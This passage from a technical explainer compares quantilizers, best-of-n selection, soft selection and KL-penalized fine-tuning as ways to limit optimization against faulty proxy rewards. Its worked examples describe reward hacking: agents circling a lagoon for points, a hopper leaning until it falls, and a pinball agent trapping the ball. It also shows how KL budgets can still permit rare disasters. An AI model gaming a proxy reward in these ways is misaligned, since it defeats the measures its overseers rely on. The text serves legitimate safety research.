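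Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds that peak by comparing proxy and true rewards on a sample of answers, then solving for the setting at which further optimization stops raising the true reward. People or a more expensive model must supply the true rewards once, much as when q is set from the proxy's measured error. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of samples, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. The resulting policy is within about 0.007 nats of the one a KL penalty would produce for the same average reward. By the argument for best-of-n, its ratio is at most the average number of samples.

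In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to one prompt from a small language model and deliberately made the proxy reward wrong for the highest-scoring answers. Even when it was wrong for only the top 5 percent, a well-tuned softer selection rule earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then trained small reward models on labels from a better one, in some cases corrupting 25 percent of the labels. With some of these reward models, true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger. When the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the unchanged reference model did best.

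Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall on questions with checkable answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and let a reward model choose. Besides plain best-of-n, they tested a version with a penalty for unusual answers, which they call caution. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. An answer for which it predicts badly is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge, so the method subtracts the prediction error from its score. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, first at the best n and then at n = 512:

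| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helped in every case but did not remove the fall. Picking the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best on the two harder tests, which suggests that using the reward model's scores made the results worse there. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions, so its success on the other tests is some evidence that the method carries over to new material.

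They prefer this approach to methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the base model. They argue that such methods hold back good but unusual answers as much as exploits. The same objection applies to a quantilizer, because its cap is the same for all outputs. But a quantilizer does not have to detect which answers are exploits, as caution does.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, ran a similar test on simulated robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. At each decision, their program drew up to 75 candidate movements from the model, predicted the result of each in a simulator, and executed the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. They then introduced errors into the simulator's predictions,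 such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too strongly.

Across all 60 task settings, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 with the faulty simulator raised the average rate of safe completion slightly, from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8 percent. The sharp drops came in cases that Khattar and colleagues picked out to show the effect. In one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, safe completion fell from 34 percent with 30 candidates to 14 percent with 50, then partly recovered with 75.

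Even a rule that excluded movements predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. As the number of candidates grew from 5 to 75, the number of decisions in which this rule chose an unsafe movement that had been predicted to be safe rose from 95 to 161. The ratio cap is also weak in this setting because it applies to each decision separately, and the robot makes up to 40 decisions in an episode.

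### Picking less sharply

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from γ and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 this is the same as a single draw from γ, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian and colleagues analysed this rule in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). When scores lie between 0 and 1, they showed that the KL divergence from γ is at most the logarithm of:

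n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−β))

The same expression caps the probability ratio. Each of the n draws is chosen with probability at most 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−β)), so the ratio is at most n times that value. With n = 100 and β = 2, the cap is about 7, compared with 100 for plain best-of-n. The cap for plain best-of-n keeps growing with n, but the soft rule's cap never exceeds exp(2), or about 7.4, so a designer can add samples without loosening the guarantee much.

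Aminian and colleagues also bounded how much true reward each method loses when the proxy is faulty. The bound for best-of-n depends on the largest error the proxy makes on any answer. The bound for the soft rule depends on an average that gives extra weight to large errors, plus a term for not always taking the top answer. The soft rule has the better bound if the proxy has a few large errors, and best-of-n does if the proxy is accurate. These bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show which method does better on a given task.

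The experiment agrees with the theory. It used a language model with 1 billion parameters, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and another language model to judge true harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and the soft rule reduced this decline. But all the scores stayed near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little to gain.

On the robot tasks, Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β with 75 candidates. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent. When it responded too strongly, β = 8 raised it from 47.8 to 52.2 percent. With misplaced objects, the best gain was about one percentage point. No single β was best in all three conditions, and they identified the best values from the same episodes they report, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

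Random selection protects against errors in the scores, so it should help less once those errors are corrected. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combined scores from four small language models to choose among up to 200 answers to GSM8K problems. They fitted each model's weight on 200 problems with known answers. With the fitted weights, always keeping the top-scoring answer did better than choosing at random by score.

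A second experiment paired a model that answers questions about images with a proxy deliberately made wrong at a chosen rate. When the proxy was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the fitted weight became negative and the system learned to avoid the proxy's recommendations.

Fitting weights doesn't always help on new tasks. When Khattar and colleagues tried it on the robots, it reversed the fall in one group of tasks, raising the share of episodes with 75 candidates that ended in safe completion from 70 to 86 percent. Over all the held-out tasks, it made almost no difference when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and it made results worse when the arm responded too weakly.

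Randomizing also doesn't protect an agent that randomizes over the wrong things. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an example with one good state, which one action leads to, and one state with a faulty reward signal, which many actions lead to. An agent that picks actions at random, favouring higher scores, ends up in the faulty state nearly every time. The paper's quantilizing agent picks at random from high-reward states instead, so it ends up in the faulty state half the time.

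### Imitating only the best demonstrations

Sampling needs a base distribution that a program can draw from on demand, but for many tasks the designers have only a fixed set of recordings of people. Carey built his quantilizers from such recordings. He ranked whole recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on those to predict what the person did in each situation, a method called behavioural cloning. An "action" in the theory thus corresponds to a way of playing a whole episode, and the proxy and the hidden cost are totals for the episode.

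He tested this on three games and altered the rewards in each so that the proxy and the true utility came apart:

| Game | Recordings | Proxy reward | True utility | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Finish in as few steps as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
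| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there, where it scored indefinitely |

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills. The experimenter recorded all 901 runs by hand. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Carey recorded part of the data and a student volunteer recorded the rest, over about four hours in total. Carey's two counts, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735 rather than 3,835. The pinball recordings came from a public collection of people playing Atari games.

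For each game, Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the recordings and with an optimizer, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy reward. He trained each quantilizer from five random starting points. His description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of his results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, since his discussion of the results includes a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

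In all three games, the optimizer scored high on the proxy but low on true utility, and the quantilizers achieved higher true utility than the optimizer. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, while larger values of q gave no substantial improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

Carey nevertheless claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". The description of the experiment code on mtrazzi's GitHub goes further, claiming that quantilization achieved better true reward than both imitation and reinforcement learning in every game. The paper's results section does not support either claim as it applies to imitation.

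### Why the results departed from the theory

The theoretical case for quantilizers was strongest in Video Pinball, where trapping the ball can only lower true utility, but they performed best in Hopper, where the omitted reward has no upper limit.

Part of the gap comes from the imitation step. The theory assumes that the agent draws from the top fraction itself, but as Carey points out, a trained network only approximates that fraction from a limited number of recordings. At q = 0.01, only about 9 recordings remain in Mountain Car, 38 in Hopper and 4 in Video Pinball, which also used by far the largest network of the three. A smaller q should by construction raise the proxy reward, but Carey saw no clear trend in Video Pinball. The network had evidently not learned to imitate its recordings, so Video Pinball was a poor test of the theory.

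In Hopper, the network estimated for each joint how likely the person was to push one way, push the other way or do nothing, and the agent applied the average instead of drawing an action at random. If people push forward half the time and backward half the time, the average is no push, which may be something nobody did in that situation. The ratio cap covers only outputs drawn at random from the chosen fraction, so it did not apply here either.

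The guarantee also does not ensure that a quantilizer will beat an imitator, which depends on how well the proxy ranks the demonstrations. In Hopper, demonstrations with more forward lean also tended to show better hopping, so the ones the proxy ranked highest were better, even though maximizing lean makes the robot fall over. Quantilization is meant for cases like this, where the proxy is informative within the range of human behaviour but misleading beyond it.

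In Mountain Car, the proxy gives reward for every step the car spends on the right, and the episode ends when the car reaches the finish. A player who lingered on the right-hand slope would therefore have scored higher than one who finished at once. The top recordings may have included some of these slower runs, and imitating them would make the agent worse.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reported a smaller direct test before Carey's. On a simple grid, a quantilizing agent collected about as much observed reward as a standard reinforcement learning agent and much more true reward, but its results varied more between runs. The paper also proves a limit on the loss for an agent that can reach and stay in any state. If at most 0.1 percent of states have faulty rewards and high-reward states are common enough, a quantilizing agent loses at most about 6 percent of the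 maximum reward in the long run.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published another direct test of a q-quantilizer since Carey's paper. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for more experiments on how much limited optimization improves safety and how much it reduces performance. The best-of-n experiments come closest, but they mainly compare choosing the top-scoring sample with softer or penalized versions of that choice. They don't test the simplest quantilizer, which picks uniformly at random from the top k of n samples and would need no extra samples or training.

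## The KL penalty and how its guarantee differs from a quantilizer's

Best-of-n and quantilizers leave the model as it is and choose among its outputs. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty changes the model's own probabilities. The model earns the proxy reward r(x) for each output x and pays β for every nat of divergence from the reference model, so training tries to raise this quantity:

Σ π(x)·r(x) − β·KL(π‖γ)

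A large β keeps the policy π near the reference γ. (The β in soft best-of-n worked the other way round, because it multiplied the score.)

### The policy that solves the penalized problem

A formula gives the best policy exactly. Multiply each output's probability under γ by exp(r(x)/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(x) = γ(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ γ(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

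This reweighting is exponential tilting. To check that no policy does better, rearrange the formula to get the reward: r(x) = β·ln(π*(x)/γ(x)) + β·ln Z. Put this into the objective for any policy π, and the terms with γ cancel. What remains is:

β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique best policy.

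Maximizing expected reward under a hard limit on KL divergence from γ leads to the same formula. Because π* maximizes the penalized objective, no policy with the same or smaller KL divergence from γ can have higher expected reward. Setting the limit therefore amounts to choosing β.

In the boat race, with the players' habits as γ and a hidden cost of 200 for circling in the lagoon, tilting gives these results:

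| Policy | Average proxy reward | Chance of the lagoon | KL from γ, in nats | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 50 | 79.7 | 2.4% | 0.06 | 74.9 |
| Tilted, β = 25 | 85.0 | 5.1% | 0.22 | 74.9 |
| Tilted, β = 10 | 98.7 | 27% | 1.18 | 44.0 |
| Tilted, β = 5 | 116.1 | 84% | 3.66 | −52.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 96.0 | 5.0% | 1.33 | 86.0 |

The tilted policy with β = 10 has a lower KL divergence from the players than the quantilizer does, and it scores higher. It also goes to the lagoon more than five times as often. With β = 25, the two methods take about the same risk, but the quantilizer earns 11 more points. Tilting responds to the size of a score, so at β = 10 the lagoon's 20-point lead over the perfect run multiplies its relative weight by exp(2), or about 7.4. The quantilizer raises the probability of both by the same factor because both are among the top courses.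 The example favours the quantilizer because the highest score comes from an exploit. If the 120 points were honestly earned, the tilted policy with β = 10 would beat the quantilizer on true utility while staying closer to γ.

Tilting uses the size of scores, so its strength also depends on their units. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't affect its behavior.

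### The same formula in control, economics and reinforcement learning

Exponential tilting is much older than language-model fine-tuning, and in its earlier uses the base distribution usually had nothing to do with trust. In control theory, the base distribution describes a system's passive dynamics, meaning how the system behaves when no controller acts on it. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) let a controller choose the probability of each next state directly, minimizing the cost of the states it visits plus the KL divergence between its choice and the passive dynamics. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without the KL term, the controller would put all its probability on the lowest-cost state.

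Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin fair gives an average cost of 0.5. Making it land tails every time incurs a KL penalty of ln 2, about 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at about 0.38, when the coin lands heads 27 percent of the time.

For longer tasks, the controller multiplies the passive probability of each next state by exp(−v), where v is the expected total cost from that state onwards, and renormalizes. Solving for v ordinarily requires a search over actions in every state. This formula replaces the search, and the equation becomes linear in exp(−v). On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found the lengths of the shortest paths about five times faster than standard dynamic programming.

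*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applies the formula to whole trajectories. The best distribution over paths is the uncontrolled one multiplied by exp(−total cost) and renormalized. A method Kappen published in 2005 for continuous systems with Gaussian noise is a special case. One test was to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. Going left is as good as going right, and the solution gave the first move equal probability in each direction.

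In KL control, the divergence represents effort. The passive dynamics rule out physically impossible moves, but a harmful move can take as little effort as a harmless one.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, got the same formula from a theory of bounded rationality, meaning choice with limited time and effort. The base distribution is what the decision-maker would do without thinking, and the divergence is the cost of thinking. They made three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities:

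- It depends only on how probable the narrower set is, given the wider one.
- The costs of successive steps add up.
- Reaching a less probable set costs more.

Only a multiple of the negative log probability satisfies all three. Choosing by expected gain minus this penalty gives exponential tilting, with 1/β in place of β because the paper's constant is the reciprocal of the one used here.

Ortega and Braun also address an old puzzle about satisficing, which is that a decision-maker who explicitly weighed the benefits of an option against the effort of finding it would face a harder problem than one who simply maximized. They suppose that he draws options at random, remembers the best and stops when time runs out. Over many such decisions, the distribution of his choices is approximately the tilted distribution, with the number of draws playing the role of 1/β. They state a theorem that the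 difference between these distributions shrinks exponentially as the number of draws increases. But both distributions converge on always choosing the best option, so the theorem is not very informative about small numbers of draws.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a main advantage of the theory: a program can sample the tilted distribution exactly without scoring every option. If the highest possible reward is known, one way to do this is to draw x from γ, keep it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), and otherwise draw again. The average number of draws is exactly the probability ratio of the top-scoring output, which is about 5 for the boat with β = 25. Sampling this way therefore takes more computing time when the ratio is larger. Training doesn't have this added computation because it changes the model's probabilities directly.

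Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses a uniform base distribution, in which every action is equally likely. For N actions, a policy's KL divergence from this distribution is ln N minus the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. Penalizing the divergence is therefore the same as rewarding the policy for higher entropy. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that this problem is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when actions have predictable results, and to variational inference, which is approximate, when they don't.

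*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual reasons for the entropy bonus: it improves exploration, encourages the agent to learn several solutions and makes it robust to disturbances. These reasons favor variety but don't show that the base is safe. With a uniform base over the ten boat courses, the lagoon's starting probability is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and tilting with β = 10 raises it to 77 percent instead of 27 percent.

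Galashov and colleagues also doubted that a uniform base is sensible when there are many possible actions. They trained the base alongside the agent and hid part of the situation from the base so that it would learn general habits, such as walking or moving forward. This sped up learning on some tasks. But a base that learns from the agent provides no outside standard for the agent's behaviour, and as they point out, the objective then favours no particular behaviour in advance.

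The formula is the same in every setting, and any safety comes from what people know about γ. A language model fine-tuned towards its reference inherits whatever was good or bad in the reference, as a quantilizer does.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

RLHF developers commonly use a KL penalty, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that few people understood why. They first explain that, for a model trained on reward alone, the best policy is to always produce the highest-scoring text, or to choose only among texts that tie for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse, and cite signs of it in translation, summarization, dialogue and code, where models became repetitive and less fluent.

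Reward hacking can make the collapse worse, but it is a separate problem. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could write only one text. This reason for the KL penalty does not depend on errors in the proxy reward.

In their reading, the reference model is a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any evidence, and the reward supplies the evidence. Suppose that rewards are never positive, and that output x is acceptable with probability exp(r(x)). If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for example, "acceptable" means inoffensive. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of outputs that are known to be acceptable:

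P(x | acceptable) = γ(x)·exp(r(x)) / P(acceptable)

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1 and Z = P(acceptable). A real network may not be able to represent it exactly, so training searches the policies the network can represent for the one with the lowest KL(π‖π*), the same quantity as in the derivation above.

The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer can fail by choosing the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly. The KL penalty does not help with a wrong target. If the reward model overrates an exploit, the error counts as evidence for the exploit, and the update shifts probability towards it.

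A quantilizer also fits the Bayesian reading. Korbak and colleagues discuss yes-or-no evidence, such as the requirement that a dialogue system never curse. The target is then the reference model with the cursing removed and everything else scaled up. Quantilizing does the same, with "this output is in the top fraction q" as the evidence. That evidence has probability q under γ, so each output that qualifies becomes 1/q times as likely, apart from the one on the threshold. A quantilizer therefore uses a score only to decide whether an output belongs in the top group, whereas exponential tilting makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to the others for every additional β points, however high its score already is.

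Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Reward maximization without a KL term leads to degenerate models, while generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They infer that KL-regularized fine-tuning succeeds because it also matches a target distribution. Their argument is persuasive about fluency and variety, but it leaves open how well a model holds up under a faulty reward.

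They also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that average reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Tilting does produce this pattern if rewards under γ follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In that case, tilting raises the average by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. It is less clear whether this accounts for the measurements, since real rewards need not follow a bell curve and training may not reach the tilted policy.

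### A cap on every ratio and a cap on the average

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/q). Many policies that exceed the 1/q cap on some actions also satisfy this KL bound.

Suppose people do something disastrous once in a million tries, and the designers allow a KL budget of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses up to the whole budget and causes the disaster at most once in 10,000 tries. Now take a policy that causes the disaster 38 percent of the time and otherwise behaves just as people do:

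- The disaster is 380,000 times as likely as under γ. The logarithm of 380,000 is 12.85, and 38 percent of that is 4.88.
- Everything else is 0.62 times as likely. The logarithm of 0.62 is −0.48, and 62 percent of that is −0.30.

The total is 4.59 nats, within the budget. The penalty for an enormous ratio is only its logarithm, and making a disaster rarer under γ raises that logarithm slowly:

| How often people cause the disaster | Quantilizer with q = 0.01, at most | Policy with a KL budget of ln 100, at most |
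|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 18% |

Making the base distribution a thousand times safer makes a quantilizer's result a thousand times safer, but under a KL budget it lowers the worst-case risk only from 38 to 25 percent.

These are worst cases, and training will approach them only if the proxy reward for the disaster is high enough. If all other outputs score the same, the tilted policy causes the one-in-a-million disaster 2 percent of the time when the disaster scores 10β higher, 38 percent of the time at 13.3β and 96 percent at 17β. A quantilizer would cause it at most once in 10,000 tries in all three cases. The protection from the KL penalty thus depends on how far the proxy can overrate a rare output, so it can be weaker when rewards are heavy-tailed,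 meaning that extreme values are not so rare.

The KL budget does carry a guarantee on hidden cost, and it follows from the derivation of tilting. Put t·C(x), the hidden cost times any positive number t, in the place of the reward, and set β to 1. No policy can then score above ln Z, which gives:

E_π[C] ≤ ( KL(π‖γ) + ln E_γ[exp(t·C)] ) / t

A quantilizer's designers need to know only the average hidden cost C under γ. With a KL penalty, they need the average of exp(t·C), which the worst outcomes dominate. Suppose a one-in-a-million disaster has a cost of one million and every other outcome has a cost of zero. The average cost under γ is then 1, and the quantilizer's is at most 100, but a policy that uses its whole KL budget to make the disaster more likely has an average cost of about 380,000.

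This mathematical comparison shows that a policy's KL divergence from γ is not enough to establish the guarantee a ratio cap gives, because two policies with the same divergence can differ greatly in how often they cause a rare harm.

Both methods protect against anything that never happens under γ, since any finite KL budget rules it out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even if the base is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 0.05, an agent could cause a high-scoring disaster 5 percent of the time, even if no person has ever caused one.

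The protection also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) describes training an agent to stay close to an expert who obeys safety constraints, so the base is trusted. The method has only recordings of the expert, so it cannot calculate KL(π‖γ) and uses KL(γ‖π) instead. This penalizes the agent for neglecting what the expert does, but it stays finite when the agent does things the expert never would. With a budget of ln 100 on KL(γ‖π), an agent could spend 99 percent of its time doing such things. The paper warns that small divergences from the expert may have high costs.

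### When the penalty does cap the ratio

If rewards have a known range, the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem also limits every ratio. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The ratio for output x is exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1 because it is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so no ratio can exceed exp(1/β).

The cap is useful only if β is fairly large. A cap of 100, which a quantilizer has at q = 0.01, requires β of about 0.22. With β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution could happen about 2 percent of the time under the tilted policy. With β = 0.05 the cap is 485 million, which gives no useful protection. At the same cap, the quantilizer also earns at least as much average reward, by Taylor and Carey's optimality argument.

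Designers can often prove a tighter limit, because Z is at least exp((average reward under γ)/β). The largest ratio is therefore at most exp((highest reward − average reward)/β). For the boat with β = 25, this limit is 6.6, and the actual ratio for the lagoon is 5.1.

Replacing scores with ranks can achieve the same thing even when the original rewards are unbounded. For example, best-of-n, which has a cap of n, is the exact solution for a percentile-based reward that Sessa and colleagues found.

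These caps all apply to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes methods that calculate the best policy under a KL constraint, then fit the network to it by supervised learning. As with distilled best-of-n, a close fit on average can hide large errors on rare outputs. If the exact solution causes a disaster once in 10,000 tries, a network only 0.1 nats away from it could cause one about 2 percent of the time, more than 200 times as often. The network's score on the penalized objective would be only 0.1β lower, which a developer could easily miss.

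### Why adding log-probability to the reward is not enough

As Carey pointed out, an agent that only adds a bonus for likely actions to the reward still settles on one action, the one with the highest r(a) + β·ln γ(a). The reason becomes clear from splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

−β·KL(π‖γ) = β·Σ π(a)·ln γ(a) + β·(entropy of π)

The log-probability bonus is the first part. Without the entropy term, the objective is an average of the actions' totals, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Putting all the probability on the action with the highest total maximizes this average. The entropy term makes it worthwhile to spread the probability out.

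In the boat race with β = 25, the bonus makes the agent miss two targets in every race, which happens to be harmless. With β = 10, the lagoon's total is 73.9 and the next best course's is 72.0, so the agent always goes to the lagoon. Under the full KL penalty with the same β, it goes there 27 percent of the time.

The bonus also depends on how finely the designers divide up the actions. Suppose they record the course that misses two targets as 100 slightly different courses, each with a hundredth of the original probability. Tilting gives the 100 courses the same combined probability as before. Under the bonus with β = 25, each loses another 115 points, and the agent switches to missing four targets.

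## KL penalties for stable training, KL penalties for safety, and training without a reference model

The KL penalty described so far measures distance from a fixed, trusted policy. Reinforcement learning researchers also use KL divergence to keep training stable. For that purpose, they measure distance from the policy as it was one update earlier, which does not control how far the final policy ends up from the initial one.

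### Keeping each update small

A reinforcement learning program improves its policy in rounds. It lets the current policy act, estimates which actions did better than average, and makes those actions more likely. The estimates come from situations the current policy reached. If the policy changes a lot, it will reach other situations, where the estimates may be wrong.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much change the estimates can support. They proved that:

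performance of the new policy ≥ its estimated performance − C × KL(old‖new)

The divergence here is the largest in any state, and C = 4·A·d/(1−d)². A is the largest amount by which any action does better or worse than the policy's average, and d is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. If a program maximizes the right-hand side in every round and its estimates are exact, performance never falls, because the program can always leave the policy unchanged.

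With d = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A, so the penalty allows only tiny policy updates. The practical method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), therefore replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the average divergence between the old and new policies in each update.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced a simpler method, PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The objective is clipped so that, at the usual setting, raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad action's ratio below 0.8 brings no further improvement. The researchers also tried a KL penalty whose weight doubles after an update that moves the policy too far and halves after one that moves it too little.

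They compared these versions on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that random movement earned 0 and the best result earned 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 and the best KL penalty 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because one robot scored far below random movement.

Both methods deal with errors in the program's estimates of reward, not errors in the reward itself. After each round, both set the next limit relative to the new policy.

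### How small steps add up

Suppose the CoastRunners boat starts with a 1 percent chance of going to the lagoon, and each update raises the odds by a third. Exponentially tilting the previous policy has this effect if the lagoon always scores higher than the other courses by the same amount.

| Updates | Chance of the lagoon | KL from the starting policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 8 | 9% | 0.12 |
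| 16 | 50% | 1.62 |
| 24 | 91% | 3.89 |
| 32 | 99% | 4.50 |

No single update moves the policy by more than about 0.01 nats, the target that worked best for PPO's adaptive KL penalty. The 32 small divergences add up to only 0.14 nats, yet the policy ends 4.50 nats from its start. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step's length, so taking twice as many steps, each half as long, would halve the sum and leave the policy in the same place.

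In an appendix, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule. If every round reaches the exact optimum under a penalty of weight β, measured from the previous round's policy, then after k rounds the policy is:

π_k(x) ∝ γ(x)·exp(k·r(x)/β)

This is the policy that a single penalty of weight β/k, measured from the original γ, would produce. So the 32 updates to the boat are equivalent to one penalty 1/32 as strong. As the rounds continue, the effective penalty shrinks towards zero and the policy approaches a maximizer.

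PPO's clipping resembles a quantilizer's cap on the probability ratio, but it limits each update separately, so the changes compound in the same way. At a ratio of 1.2 per update, the total ratio passes 100 after 26 updates. For a language model, the clipping also applies separately to each token (a word or fragment of a word), so a 100-token answer could become 1.2^100, or about 80 million, times as likely in one update while every token stays within the clipping range. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so even a single token's ratio can exceed the range.

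### Why the two penalties are easy to confuse

Both uses are called a "KL penalty", and both formulas usually have a weight called β. In *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), for instance, the KL penalty discourages moving away from the policy that collected the data, while in most work on RLHF it discourages moving away from the reference model.

Some methods keep the policy close to both its previous version and a reference model. DeepSeek introduced one of them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and rates each answer against the group's average. Its objective clips the probability ratio between the current and previous policies and subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference model.

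The StarCraft II agent in *TStarBot-X* (2020) was trained with two KL terms. One kept it close to a version of itself from about 12 hours earlier, and the other kept it close to a fixed agent trained on human games. Only the second term kept it close to human strategies throughout training.

The reasons given for the two kinds of penalty also overlap. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes GRPO's penalty towards the reference as a way to promote "stable and controlled learning", which is the usual argument for penalizing divergence from the previous policy. A fixed reference may well make training more stable too, but a stable run can still produce a policy that exploits flaws in the reward.

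An experiment on KL penalties for stable training can therefore be mistaken for evidence about KL penalties for safety. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) removed the KL penalty from GRPO on a task that gave a reward only at the end, and errors rose during training instead of falling. But the experiment trained a model from scratch, with no reference model, and the penalty had been measured from the policy that produced the latest samples. The result supports keeping each update small, but it isn't evidence about whether a penalty protects against a faulty reward.

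### What a safety guarantee requires

For the bounds in the previous section to apply, the anchor has to stay fixed, because each replacement starts a new allowance.

The anchor also has to be a policy that people have reason to trust. Staying close to a model that is itself close to a trusted policy isn't enough. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* contains a short proof that a policy can meet that condition and still have a large KL divergence from the trusted policy. Suppose a careful pilot never enters the lagoon, and a model trained to imitate the pilot enters it once in 200 races. The pilot's divergence from the model is only 0.005 nats. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the pilot. A later section discusses whether a given reference model deserves trust.

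The total KL divergence has to be limited, and a penalty may not be enough to limit it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* tried the usual constant penalty per token and found no weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. The paper switched to a hard limit on the total divergence over the whole conversation.

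They also recommend thinking in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token. One of their budgets was 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. A policy may use all 20 nats in one place, which is enough to turn a particular output with a one-in-485-million chance into a certainty. The average of less than 0.08 nats per token therefore makes the budget sound stricter than it is.

### Recipes that drop the reference penalty

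Many recent recipes for training language models to reason leave out the KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. They typically use GRPO or one of its variants to train on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

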